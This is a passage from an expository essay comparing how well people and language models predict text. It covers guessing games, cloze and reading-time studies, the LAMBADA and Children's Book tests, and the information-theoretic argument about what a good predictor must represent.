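A third problem is that the researchers pooled answers from different players, which assumes that everyone has the same probabilities. Buck and colleagues call this a "dubious assumption". Pooling helped Cover and King's bettors, but here it probably makes the human score worse, because the comparison method in effect averages 1/h(t) rather than the probabilities. If two players give the right token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the values of 1/h(t) are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, which gives a score of 2.32 bits, worse than the 2 bits the players average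 when scored separately.

One commenter on the forum post nearly matched GPT-2 small on the set of 40 questions, scoring 747 points against the 12-layer model's 755. A 24-layer model scored 866 and a two-layer model scored −55. The commenter usually knew which token was likelier but had trouble with calibration, especially when choosing between 90% and 99%. Another commenter scored 175 in a game where the two-layer model scored 921. Two volunteers are weak evidence about people in general, and the difference between the two-layer model's scores suggests that results depend heavily on which questions come up.

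As with betting, poor calibration is properly counted in a person's loss, but it doesn't reflect ignorance of the text. Whether tokens were whole words mattered less here than in the guessing game. The correct token was a whole word for 84 of the 120 prompts, and the conclusions were the same when only those prompts were used.

After peer review, Roger wrote in a comment on the forum post that the original results were "slightly overstated". The wording about GPT-2 small is awkward, but on any reading Roger withdrew the claim that this model clearly beats people. Roger remained confident that people "get crushed" by the smallest base models anyone uses to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B. In their 2024 abstract, Shlegeris and colleagues name GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large as models that consistently beat people. The claim that remained after review is therefore about models with roughly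 a billion parameters, which are still tiny by 2026 standards.

### A podcast with fifty guesses per word

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison without the tokenisation problem in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They divided the transcript of a half-hour podcast into six parts and recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk for each part. Those assigned a later part first listened to the story up to that point. Participants typed a guess for every word, with the previous ten words on screen, and the researchers corrected their spelling.

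The average participant guessed 28% of the words correctly, close to the 29% in the guessing game. Always guessing "the" would have been correct for 6% of the words. A 48-layer version of GPT-2 guessed 36% correctly.

The 28% is the average score of individuals, although Buck and colleagues describe it as the score of an ensemble of 50 people. The group's score, which is the share of words for which the most common answer was right, was 36.8%, nearly the same as GPT-2's 36.0%. The most common human answer and GPT-2's top prediction were both right for 27.6% of the words, only the human answer was right for another 9.2%, and only GPT-2's was right for 8.4%.

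GPT-2 was therefore clearly better than a typical person but no better than a vote among 50 people. The guessing game scored people one at a time, so nobody knows how a vote would have done on OpenWebText. A group might have gained eight or nine points there too, but would still have been far behind GPT-3. The podcast is also only one text, and a spoken story may suit people better than a random web page. But the participants could see only ten words, while GPT-2 had up to 1,024 tokens of context.

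The share of participants who gave the same word understated how likely that word was to be right. When more than 40% agreed on a word, it was right over 95% of the time. GPT-2's probabilities erred in the same direction. If we used the group's shares as probabilities, the group's loss would therefore be higher than necessary given what the group knew about the story.

Goldstein and colleagues also recorded brain activity from nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. They listened to the podcast without being asked to predict anything, but their brain activity still carried information about the next word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity corresponded to that prediction before the next word began, and to the word the person heard afterwards.

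Jacob, a commenter on the forum post, objected that the games test whether people can access their brain's predictions, turn them into explicit judgements and click the right button, all with very little practice, rather than how well the brain predicts language. Jacob argued that GPT-3 would do terribly if someone wired it to a robot and sat it in front of the same website, but nobody would conclude that it was bad at predicting text. Jacob thought the brain's predictions were probably at least as good as the models', because people were better at reading, writing and mathematics.

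The recordings support the first half of this argument, since people do seem to predict words all the time without trying to. But they don't show that these hidden predictions are more accurate than the ones people type, let alone than GPT-3's. The inference from other skills is also weak, as other commenters replied, because people may be good at mathematics for reasons that have nothing to do with predicting web pages. A brain also has little use for predicting which of two synonyms a stranger will choose, while a model's loss depends on many such choices. There may be no part of the brain that predicts text better than GPT-3, even if we could read its predictions directly.

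### The claim that people have a perplexity of 12

Before these experiments, a widely cited comparison suggested that people predicted text better than language models. A slide from a talk on GPT-3 by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed human perplexity as about 12 and GPT-3's as 20.5. Buck and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and others, in which nobody predicted any words.

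Shen's participants rated sentences on a scale from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). The researchers scored each source of sentences by dividing its number of 3s by its number of 0s. They fitted a curve relating this score to perplexity for the language models, then extended the curve to the score of sentences written by people, which gave a perplexity of 12.

The best model on the curve was a small LSTM, an older kind of neural network, whose sentences were much less convincing than real ones. The human score was therefore far outside the range of the data. The curve was a cubic polynomial, and a cubic that fits a few points well can take almost any value outside their range. The two perplexities on the slide also came from different collections of text, though Buck and colleagues think this made little difference.

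Even a better curve would at best have given the perplexity of a hypothetical language model that writes as convincingly as a person. Treating this as human perplexity assumes that people predict text the way such a model does.

OpenAI once gave an even lower human perplexity, between 1 and 2, for a test called LAMBADA, on which GPT-3 scored 3.0. It cited no source, and the number was probably an educated guess. The test consists of single words that people had managed to guess from a long passage, so people are bound to score well on it. It doesn't measure how well they predict text that wasn't selected this way.

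### Why good writers can be bad predictors

GPT-2's writing often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and almost any literate adult wrote better, so it seems odd that it could match or beat people at predicting what people write. The AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments on the post by Buck and colleagues.

Barnett thought it misleading to call the models of the time "wildly superhuman at language modeling", because they were built to write text. He compared them to a robot trained to play tennis by imitating professionals, which we would judge by how well it played, not by how well it predicted a professional's next muscle movement. Shah replied that the surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, so a model that predicts tokens better also predicts whole texts better. Shah added that writing a novel is a different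 task, much as composing music is different from playing it.

Barnett then tried to show that people were better at whole texts too. His argument used the true distribution of internet articles, including those that people might have written but didn't. An article by a human expert would have a fairly high probability in this distribution, because experts write such articles. An article by a 2022 language model would have almost none, because sooner or later it would contain something that no person would write. Shah answered that this comparison was about the samples each side produces, and was little evidence of how well either side knew the whole distribution. Shah could certainly produce articles by Rohin Shah better than any model could, but that is true by definition and doesn't help Shah predict what everybody else on the internet will write.

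Part of the disagreement comes from two averages that look alike. Let p be the true distribution of texts and q the distribution of the person or model we are judging. Then

loss when predicting = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

implausibility when writing = −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x).

The first average is the ordinary loss, which penalizes a predictor for assigning low probability to anything people write. The second measures how likely a person is to write the texts that q produces, and it penalizes q for the unlikely ones.

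Suppose a story can continue in four equally common ways. A person assigns a probability of 97% to one of them and 1% to each of the others. A model assigns 20% to each of the four and the remaining 20% to nonsense.

| | Average loss when predicting | Continuations that make sense | Chance that ten in a row make sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 5.0 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Model | 2.3 bits | 80% | 11% |

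The model is an excellent predictor because putting a fifth of its probability on nonsense raises its loss only 0.3 bits above the entropy of 2 bits. But a fifth of what it writes is nonsense, so a set of ten continuations will usually include some. The person never writes nonsense but is a terrible predictor, because three times out of four the author wrote something the person thought very unlikely.

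Real people are not this stubborn when they predict someone else's text. They can imitate other styles and imagine other opinions, though only up to a point. Barnett accepted that a person's loss would probably be very high, because people wouldn't think to give any probability to some kinds of text. The remaining dispute was mostly about which task should be called "language modelling". Shah seems right about who predicts better, and Barnett's argument is really about the quality of writing.

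In the guessing game, one player guessed "deserved" where the author had written "earned", and "drive" where the author had written "dedication". Both guesses were wrong, though each would probably have made a good sentence. Predicting well requires knowing how often people choose each suitable word, whereas a writer needs only one of them. A model trained to imitate text must therefore use some of its capacity for patterns that don't affect whether the text is coherent. That is why GPT-2 could predict text well but write poorly, and why predicting text better than people doesn't by itself show a better understanding of what authors mean.

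### Comparisons with newer models

No study seems to have compared people with a model from 2025 or 2026 at predicting English tokens. The closest is the Ukrainian experiment by Lavreniuk and colleagues, which included Gemma 3 27B but had people guess characters. In a new comparison on web text, models would probably outperform people by more than they did in 2022, since models have kept improving at prediction and there is no reason to think that people have.

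Recent work has mostly turned to how closely the models' predictions resemble human ones. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is to a reader, because people read predictable words faster. For years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes how, beyond a certain accuracy, further improvement now makes a model fit the human data worse. One likely reason is memory, since a large model may draw on far more of the preceding text and its training data than any person could.

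*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) tests for a similar effect in cloze answers, using the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. The reading-time results suggest that models and people find different words easy, so a model's advantage probably doesn't come only from being slightly more accurate everywhere, as a more careful reader's would.

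## Which words and kinds of text separate people from models?

A model that predicts better than people on average could still do worse on some kinds of words. If those were mostly words that depend on what a character knows or wants, the model's overall lead would be weak evidence that it understands characters. Several experiments have therefore scored different kinds of words separately. In 2015, people were much better than models at predicting names and common nouns. Large models now seem to have one of their biggest advantages on names, but much of it could come from memory.

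### Names, nouns, verbs and prepositions

Hill, Bordes and colleagues introduced the Children's Book Test in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015). Each question is 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book, with one word missing from the last. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. The person or model chooses from ten candidates, and the wrong ones are normally words of the same type from the same passage.

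In one question, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper opposes female teachers and will make trouble for her. Cropper later drives her home and is charming, and Esther feels relieved. In the last sentence, she thinks that one of the two men "had exaggerated matters a little". The answer is Baxter, although the passage names Cropper four times and Baxter only once. A reader can get this right by remembering who gave the warning and seeing why Esther no longer believes all of it.

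Fifteen native English speakers gave 2,000 answers, and for half of those answers they saw only the last sentence. The table compares their answers with those of an LSTM and a memory network, which stores pieces of the earlier text and looks up the relevant ones.

| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, last sentence only | 52% | 64% | 72% | 68% |
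| People, all 21 sentences | 82% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 41% | 54% | 81% | 80% |
| LSTM, all 21 sentences | 42% | 56% | 82% | 79% |
| Memory network | 67% | 63% | 69% | 70% |

Reading the earlier sentences raised people's scores by 30 percentage points on names and 17 on common nouns, but by only 3 on prepositions. It hardly helped the LSTM on any kind of word. Unlike people, who were using the story, the LSTM was using the words next to the gap, which are often enough to predict a verb or a preposition.

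Hill and colleagues suggest that the LSTM beat people on prepositions because several candidates were sometimes acceptable and people preferred a less common one, so its lead probably doesn't mean that people understood prepositions less well. They similarly explain the LSTM's lead on verbs when only the last sentence was shown. The model had learned which verbs are common in children's books by training on 98 of them, whereas people drew on everything they had ever read. With all 21 sentences, people were one point ahead on verbs, but each human figure comes from only about 250 answers, so this difference means little.

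The memory network stored a few words around each earlier mention of a candidate and compared them with the words around the gap. This closed about 60% of the distance between the LSTM and people on names, although the network had no special mechanism for tracking what characters believe. A model can therefore get much better at predicting names by finding the right earlier passage, so a good score on names doesn't show that it followed the story as a person would.

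The test also differs from next-token prediction because it offered only ten options and let both people and models see the words after the gap. The 82% and 42% figures show which words were hard for whom, but they are weak evidence of how well either would predict running text.

### Words that need the whole passage

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, looked for words that people can guess from a whole passage but not from its last sentence. They took passages of about 75 tokens from unpublished novels, so that nobody could know the answer from elsewhere, and removed the final word. Then they filtered the passages in four steps:

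1. They dropped a passage if any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more.
2. One person read the whole passage and guessed the word. If the guess was wrong, they dropped the passage.
3. A second person did the same.
4. Up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, they dropped the passage.

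The filtering kept 10,022 passages, about one in 25 of those that people saw. In one, a woman tells a man she thought she was going to lose the baby, and he replies that he was scared too. This surprises her because the baby wasn't planned, and he asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a". The missing word is "miscarriage". To predict it, a reader has to recognize that she suspects he wanted her to lose the baby, and that he has understood this.

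The best models of 2016 got 0.1% of the words right, while picking a random capitalized word from the passage would have got 7.3%. The same models did reasonably well on unfiltered passages from the same novels, where the best, an LSTM, got 22%. But the comparison favored people by design, because the first filtering step removed passages that models predicted easily and the next two removed passages that people found hard.

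During filtering, the first reader guessed the word in only about 15% of passages, and the second reader guessed it in only a little more than half of those. Even the passages the first reader got right were therefore far from obvious to a typical reader, and a new reader would probably miss some of the words in the final test.

Models have since become so good at LAMBADA that it no longer separates them from people, although it once seemed to require human understanding. The lowest perplexity in 2016 was 768, from a model that counted short word sequences and favoured words already in the passage. GPT-3 reached 3.0 in 2020.

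It is less clear what the models had learned. Of the missing words in LAMBADA, 48% are names and 37% are common nouns. More than 80% of the missing words also appear earlier in the passage, compared with less than 15% before people filtered the passages. A Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can look back at every earlier token. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites evidence that Transformers learn to copy and can give probabilities close to 1 to word sequences that appeared earlier in the same text. Copying alone can't solve LAMBADA, because the model must still choose which earlier word to repeat, but it makes most of the test much easier.

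The remaining 16% or so of passages, in which the word people must guess does not appear earlier, are better evidence. Guessing "miscarriage" in one of them depends on understanding what two people think of each other. In another, the narrator eats toast and fruit under a tree and notices one thing missing, and guessing "coffee" depends on knowing what people usually have for breakfast. Paperno and colleagues sorted the words by part of speech and by whether they had appeared before, but not by the kind of inference needed to guess them. They noticed that 71% of the final passages contain direct speech, against 61% before the human filtering, but did not know why dialogue might help people.

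### How model guesses differ from human ones

Both tests have a single right answer, but the cloze task lets researchers compare the whole range of guesses that people and models make. Jacobs and McCarthy compared three neural language models with people this way in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (2020). The models' predictions corresponded closely to people's answers, but gave too little probability to words that people often guessed. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang concluded in *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) that researchers can't use model output in place of human answers.

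*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* measures how far models' probabilities differ from people's answers. It uses 3,085 sentence beginnings, most seven to ten words long, with at least 100 human answers for each. The best-fitting model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, assigned an average probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people gave. Its probabilities were closer to the human percentages for words that nearly everybody or hardly anybody gave.

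The paper treats this as a fault in the models' calibration, which may be too harsh. A word's cloze share is the share of people who gave it as their answer, which can overstate how likely each person thinks the word is. The task may also push people towards words that finish the sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". In ordinary text, the next word might well be an adjective such as "large", and a good predictor has to allow for this. Because the comparison uses human answers as the standard, it can show that models differ from people but not which would better predict what an author wrote.

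Larger models matched people's answers better. For the sentence about bees, the top five guesses of a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest", while those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model included "colony" and what were probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp". Larger models also relied less on which words commonly occur together. The correlation with the frequencies of five-word sequences in Wikipedia was 0.57 for the predictions of a model with 70 million parameters, 0.44 for those of the largest model, and 0.18 for people's answers.

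### Names and rare words in reading times

Larger models predict people's reading times worse than smaller models do, even though they match people's cloze answers better. Researchers measure reading times by tracking eye movements or by having people press a key to reveal each word. They first predict the time spent on each word from simple properties, such as its length and its position in the sentence. Then they add a language model's surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. The improvement is large if readers slow down where the model's surprisal is high.

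Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit?*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicted reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people reading ten stories, and the other from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, surprisal from the smallest model fitted both sets best.

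They then looked for the words responsible. Names stood out most, followed by other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, so it gave them over four times the probability. For modal verbs such as "could", the difference was less than 1 bit. The extra parameters had mostly improved the prediction of content-heavy words, with no matching drop in the time people took to read them.

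Once a large model has seen "Elvis", it can predict "Presley" very easily. Oh and Schuler note that people read names more slowly than common nouns such as "singer", because a name brings many associations to mind. This explains part of the mismatch between model predictions and human reading times. But someone may be certain that "Presley" is coming and still linger on it, so slow reading is weaker evidence of bad prediction than a wrong guess is.

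Rarity seems to matter more generally. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, added a fourth family of models and two more sets of reading times, then divided the words into five groups by frequency. On all four sets, larger models' disadvantage in predicting reading times was greatest for the rarest group. The researchers also found that the Pythia models learned common words before rare ones during training. Learning rare words initially improved the fit to reading times, but after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, further learning made the fit worse, and more so for larger models. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had found the best fit at the same point.

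Two billion tokens is more than most people encounter in childhood. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reports that an English-speaking child typically encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. The paper attributes models' advantage in predicting words to two kinds of memory. Long-term memory covers facts and phrases from training. For example, when a text breaks off after "British astronomer Richard", Llama 3 gives high probabilities to the surnames of astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington, which few people would know. Short-term memory covers the text so far, such as the name of a minor character who appeared 200 pages earlier in a Russian novel.

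Some direct evidence supports the role of short-term memory. Models usually fit human reading times better when they can use less of the earlier text. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or nine tokens, larger models also lost more of their ability to predict rare words than smaller ones did. The evidence on long-term memory is mostly correlational, however. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* calls for experiments that measure what each reader knows, for example with a questionnaire about the facts in the text. The paper also leaves open whether people have knowledge that models lack.

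If this account is right, much of the models' lead comes from factual knowledge, such as who Carrington was, and exact recall of earlier text, such as the wording of page 12. Neither requires understanding an author's intentions. This doesn't show that models are poor at understanding intentions, because none of these studies separately analyzed the words that depend on them.

### How much depends on the book and the reader

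How well people predict text depends on the kind of text and on the reader. In *Entropy of English text*, Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998) played Shannon's guessing game with eight people and four books: a signal-processing textbook, a novel by Judith Krantz, a Disney children's book and a US government aviation handbook. Each person saw 31 letters from each of 100 passages per book and guessed the next letter. The number of guesses gave an upper bound on the entropy for each reader and book.

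The textbook had the lowest bound for seven of the eight readers. Technical prose reuses a limited set of terms and phrases, which may make its next letter easier to guess even though its content is harder than a children's book's. The handbook was the least predictable book for all four men, with bounds between 2.5 and 3.0 bits per letter, but for none of the four women. Eight readers are too few to support conclusions about men and women, but the results show that the text that is hardest to predict can differ between readers.

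Readers of the same book also differed widely. The bound for the textbook ranged from about 1.6 to 2.3 bits, a spread larger than the gap of 0.48 between Gemma 3 and the best volunteers in the Ukrainian news experiment. Some of the spread must be chance, since each figure comes from 100 letters, but a study with one or two readers could easily make people look much better or worse than they are.

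In a separate experiment on the Krantz novel, a reader guessed whole passages letter by letter. The guesses seemed to stop improving after about 32 letters of context, as they did for another reader with the textbook. Moradi and colleagues concluded that more context doesn't make English more predictable. But language models keep improving up to around 10,000 characters of context, so the plateau more likely comes from the readers or from noise in a small experiment.

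They also tried the game with LERS, a program that learns rules from examples. When it guessed the fourth letter from the previous three, the bound was 2.46 bits, slightly better than the human reader's 2.62. When it was given 31 letters, none of its rules matched the test passages, so it couldn't guess. LERS had trained on over 150 pages of the same novel, and 100 guesses are too few for a difference of 0.16 bits to mean much. Still, the pattern resembles the LSTM's on the Children's Book Test. Early programs could compete with people at predicting from nearby letters and words, but fell behind when they had to use more of the text.

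### Do bigger models close the gaps between kinds of text?

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied whether more computing power helps models equally on all texts. They trained 255 models on three different collections of text, with a hundredfold range of computing power. They assumed that loss on each kind of text falls as a power of the computing power F:

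loss = α F^−β.

Here α sets how high the loss starts and β how fast it falls. Dividing the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a baseline gives

ratio = γ F^(β₀ − β₁),

where γ is the initial gap, β₀ belongs to the baseline and β₁ to the other text. If β₀ is 0.10 and β₁ is 0.12, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the ratio by 10^−0.02, or about 0.955. The other text slowly catches up.

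On exam questions, the gap between academic subjects did narrow as computing power increased. For models trained on one of the collections, loss started at 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and engineering questions. With a hundred times the computing power, it fell to about 1.61 and 1.56. The gap also shrank for models trained on the other two collections, though on one of them loss on humanities remained 12% higher.

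Results were more mixed for written English from different countries. The gap with US English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Across ten national varieties, models improved faster on those from countries with more English speakers online (correlation 0.82 to 0.84), probably because those varieties appear more often in training data. Nigerians presumably find Nigerian English no harder to predict than Canadians find Canadian English, so human scores could reveal a difference between people and models here.

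The formula leaves out the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach. If two kinds of text have different entropies, the ratio between their losses must eventually approach the ratio between those entropies, regardless of the early trend. A model's higher loss on one kind of text may therefore mean that the model is missing something, or only that writers of such text have more freedom. A human score on the same text can help distinguish these explanations, because the text's entropy is the same for people and models. Held and colleagues tested only models, and compared school subjects and countries rather than genres such as fiction and news.

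### Asking people what the model missed

Even a complete set of paired scores would show only where people do better, not what knowledge they use to do it. Brill, Florian and colleagues (1998), in *Beyond N-Grams*, came closest to asking this directly. They had people try to improve on a language model's word choices and record which kinds of knowledge they used. The model was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a small fixed number of preceding words. Brill and colleagues wanted to know whether grammar and world knowledge could still improve its predictions much, or whether short word sequences already captured most of the useful information.

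Their method suits the question of social understanding better than any of the tests above. If a reader changed a model's "yes" to "no" and noted that the speaker is hiding a letter from her husband, that would be evidence that keeping track of a secret improved a prediction. If readers almost always gave reasons such as verb tense or topic instead, social understanding would seem less important for prediction, at least where that model fell short.

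A modern version would have to be more selective, because any reader can correct many of an n-gram model's mistakes but people could improve on few of the words predicted by a model from 2026. There may still be some, just as the most common human guess in the podcast experiment was sometimes right where GPT-2 was wrong. The researchers would also need to check the reasons people give, because people may choose a word on instinct and find a reason afterwards. One check is to remove the sentence containing the supposed clue and see whether new readers still make the same correction.

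### Where paired scores exist

No study seems to have sorted ordinary text by how much the next word depends on what somebody believes, wants or hides, and then scored people and a model on the same passages. The question about Esther and the passage about the miscarriage are the right kind of material, but the tests they come from also include names and nouns that a model can find by searching the earlier text. Scores for people and models on the same passages are scarce even for broad types of text. Most come from models that are now old, and several cover only a few selected words.

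| Kind of text | People and models on the same text | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed web pages | Shlegeris and colleagues: 29% against 56% top-1 accuracy | Separate scores for each kind of page |
| News | Lavreniuk and colleagues: at most 1.20 bits per character for the best human sessions, 0.72 for Gemma 3, in Ukrainian | English tokens with a recent model |
| Encyclopedia | None known | Human scores (a Transformer-XL score exists for Wikipedia) |
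| Fiction | Selected words only, from Hill and colleagues and Paperno and colleagues; three-letter contexts from Moradi and colleagues | Loss on every word of a story |
| Spoken story | Goldstein and colleagues: 28% against 36% top-1 accuracy | More than one story, and a recent model |
| Dialogue | None known, though many LAMBADA passages contain some | Separate scores for speech |
| Code | None known | Human scores (OpenAI has published its models' losses) |
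| Argument | Reading times for newspaper editorials, from Oh and Schuler | Human guesses or probabilities |

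## What must a good predictor represent, in theory?

We can calculate how much a predictor could reduce its loss by tracking what someone believes, wants or hides, and when it must track these things to reach a given loss. We can do this even without scores for the words that depend on them. For a single cue that matters only occasionally, the reduction is tiny.

### Which contexts a perfect predictor must tell apart

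Suppose a sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, R forever, where R is a coin flip that gives 0 or 1. One reader starts reading at an unknown point and sees 0 1. These must be the two fixed symbols, so the next symbol is the coin flip, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Another reader sees 1 0. Either the 0 was the coin flip or the 1 was, and the two cases are equally likely. The next symbol is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so this reader should also give each a probability of 1/2.

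Now suppose both readers see another 0. The first has seen 0 1 0 and knows the next symbol is 0. The second has seen 1 0 0 and knows it is 1. Before that 0, the two contexts gave the same next-symbol prediction, but a reader who had treated them as the same could not now tell which symbol comes next. The process comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to explain why a predictor may need to know more than the probabilities of the next token.

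In 1989, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed grouping pasts by their futures. Two contexts belong to the same causal state if every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both:

p(future | context A) = p(future | context B) for every future.

*What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all the information useful for prediction. Once a reader of the 0, 1, R sequence knows their position in the pattern, there are three causal states, one for each position.

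Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. For example, the numbers of heads and tails so far are sufficient for predicting the next flip of a coin of unknown bias, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) argues that a perfect language model's internal summary of a text should likewise be sufficient for predicting the next token.

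Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that any summary of the past that predicts as well as the causal states must preserve every distinction between them, except for pasts with zero probability. A summary that makes further distinctions uses more memory, so the causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic. In the example, the causal states take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of memory, while a record of the whole sequence needs another bit for every coin flip.

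A perfect predictor must represent the causal state in an exact sense: the causal state can be worked out from whatever summary of the past the predictor keeps. It must represent an author's belief only if that belief leaves some trace in the context and changes what is likely to follow. If honest and paid reviewers wrote the same words with the same probabilities, a perfect predictor would not need to tell them apart.

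The requirement is weaker for a predictor that needs to predict only a few tokens ahead, since it can merge contexts whose continuations differ only after that. A language model predicts one token at a time, but it does so at every position, so it eventually needs the later differences too. A network that reads each token once and keeps only a running summary must preserve these differences from the start, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and work out the differences when they become relevant. Shai and colleagues therefore call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

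### Averaging over what the text leaves unsaid

Causal states are defined without any mention of authors. To bring authors in, let z be a latent variable, such as whether somebody paid for a review. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | context) = Σ p(z | context) × p(next | context, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The first factor is the probability of each value, given the text so far. The second is the probability the next token would have if we knew that value. The prediction is an average of the second factor, weighted by the first.

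Suppose 90% of reviews are sincere and 10% are paid. Each word of judgement is positive with probability 0.6 in a sincere review and 0.98 in a paid one, whatever the earlier words were. Before we read anything, the probability that the first such word is positive is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.638. Each positive word multiplies the odds that the review is paid by 0.98/0.6, or about 1.63, and each negative word multiplies them by 0.02/0.4, or 0.05. After five positive words, the probability that the review is paid rises from 10% to 56%, and the probability that the next word is positive rises to 0.81. A single negative word would then bring the probability of a paid review down to 6%.

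Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this kind of formula to explain why language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Documents tend to have a consistent theme, so a model learns during training to infer the theme from the text so far, and it can infer what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue more generally that a model trained on a mixture of sources must adapt to its context, and that its loss falls as the context shows which source the text comes from.

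However, the formula alone doesn't show that a predictor uses any particular z. As a rule of probability, it holds for every variable, including ones unrelated to the text, such as the weather on the day somebody reads it. For an unrelated variable, the second factor is the same for every value of z, so averaging over z has no effect.

The belief that a review is probably paid adds no information to the context, because the reader inferred it from the context. Someone who had seen the payment records could predict better, but only because they had information that the text lacks. The belief is useful because it summarizes the text compactly. Twenty words of judgement, each either positive or negative, can form more than a million sequences, but only the number of positive words matters for predicting the next one, and that number has just 21 possible values. A predictor can store what it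 learns from the count as one number, the probability that the review is paid.

### Could a lookup table do as well?

Perfect prediction doesn't strictly require a model to calculate beliefs about people. A table listing the correct probability of each next token for every possible context would have a loss equal to the entropy, without inferring anything about an author. This is consistent with Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, because a table that treats every context separately preserves all the distinctions between causal states.

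But nobody could build such a table for English. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token contexts, while Llama 3's training text had about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but most sensible passages of any real length are also new. To predict them well, a model must apply what it learned from one context to another, using a limited number of parameters.

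The case for latent variables therefore depends on limited capacity and on the need to generalise to new text. This makes it plausible but much less exact than the theorem about causal states. A model could also get much of the benefit of detecting paid reviews from a cruder shortcut that saves capacity, such as expecting more praise after several exclamation marks. Even a perfectly compact model might not contain a variable that means "paid". Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequences, so the text alone can't determine which one a model should contain.

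### The price of ignoring a cue

The cost of ignoring a cue is the conditional mutual information between the cue and the next token:

cost = entropy of next token given the rest of the context − entropy of next token given the rest and the cue.

This is exactly the excess loss of the best predictor that ignores the cue but uses everything else.

Suppose now that a review's earlier wording shows for certain whether it is sincere or paid. A predictor that uses the wording gives a positive word a probability of 0.6 or 0.98. For one that ignores the wording, the best option is to give 0.638 every time. The table shows losses in bits, treating the next word as either positive or negative.

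| Type of review | Share | Loss using the cue | Loss ignoring it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | 90% | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Paid | 10% | 0.141 | 0.665 | 0.523 |
| Average | | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.056 |

Ignoring the cue increases the expected loss at this word by about 0.056 bits. More than 90% of that increase comes from the paid reviews, where the predictor gives far too much probability to a negative word. If only one token in 1,000 is like this one, the increase averages about 0.00006 bits per token over the whole text. We couldn't tell from a comparison like the Ukrainian one, where the gap was up to 0.48 bits per character, whether either side could spot a paid review.

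Small losses can add up, though. Ignoring a thousand cues of this kind, each relevant to a different one in 1,000 tokens, would add 0.056 bits per token to the loss. Cues often overlap, and then the total is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because using one also gives some of the benefit of the others. For example, a model that already uses the exclamation marks gains less from also using the fact that the reviewer never mentions a fault.

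The same reasoning applies to forgetting everything except the last few tokens. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) compares a predictor that does this with one that has the whole history, and relates the difference in their loss to the mutual information between past and future. Suppose past and future share I bits, and the statistics of the text don't change over time. The extra losses from remembering only the last 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on tokens then add up to I, and none is larger than the one before. Remembering only the last n tokens therefore adds at most I/n bits of loss per token. If I is 100 bits, a predictor that remembers 1,000 tokens is within 0.1 bits per token of the best possible loss.

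Such a predictor could keep no record of a promise made in the first chapter of a novel and still have a good average score. But we don't know how much information the past and future of real text share, and the amount may keep growing as texts get longer.

### How close must an imperfect predictor come?

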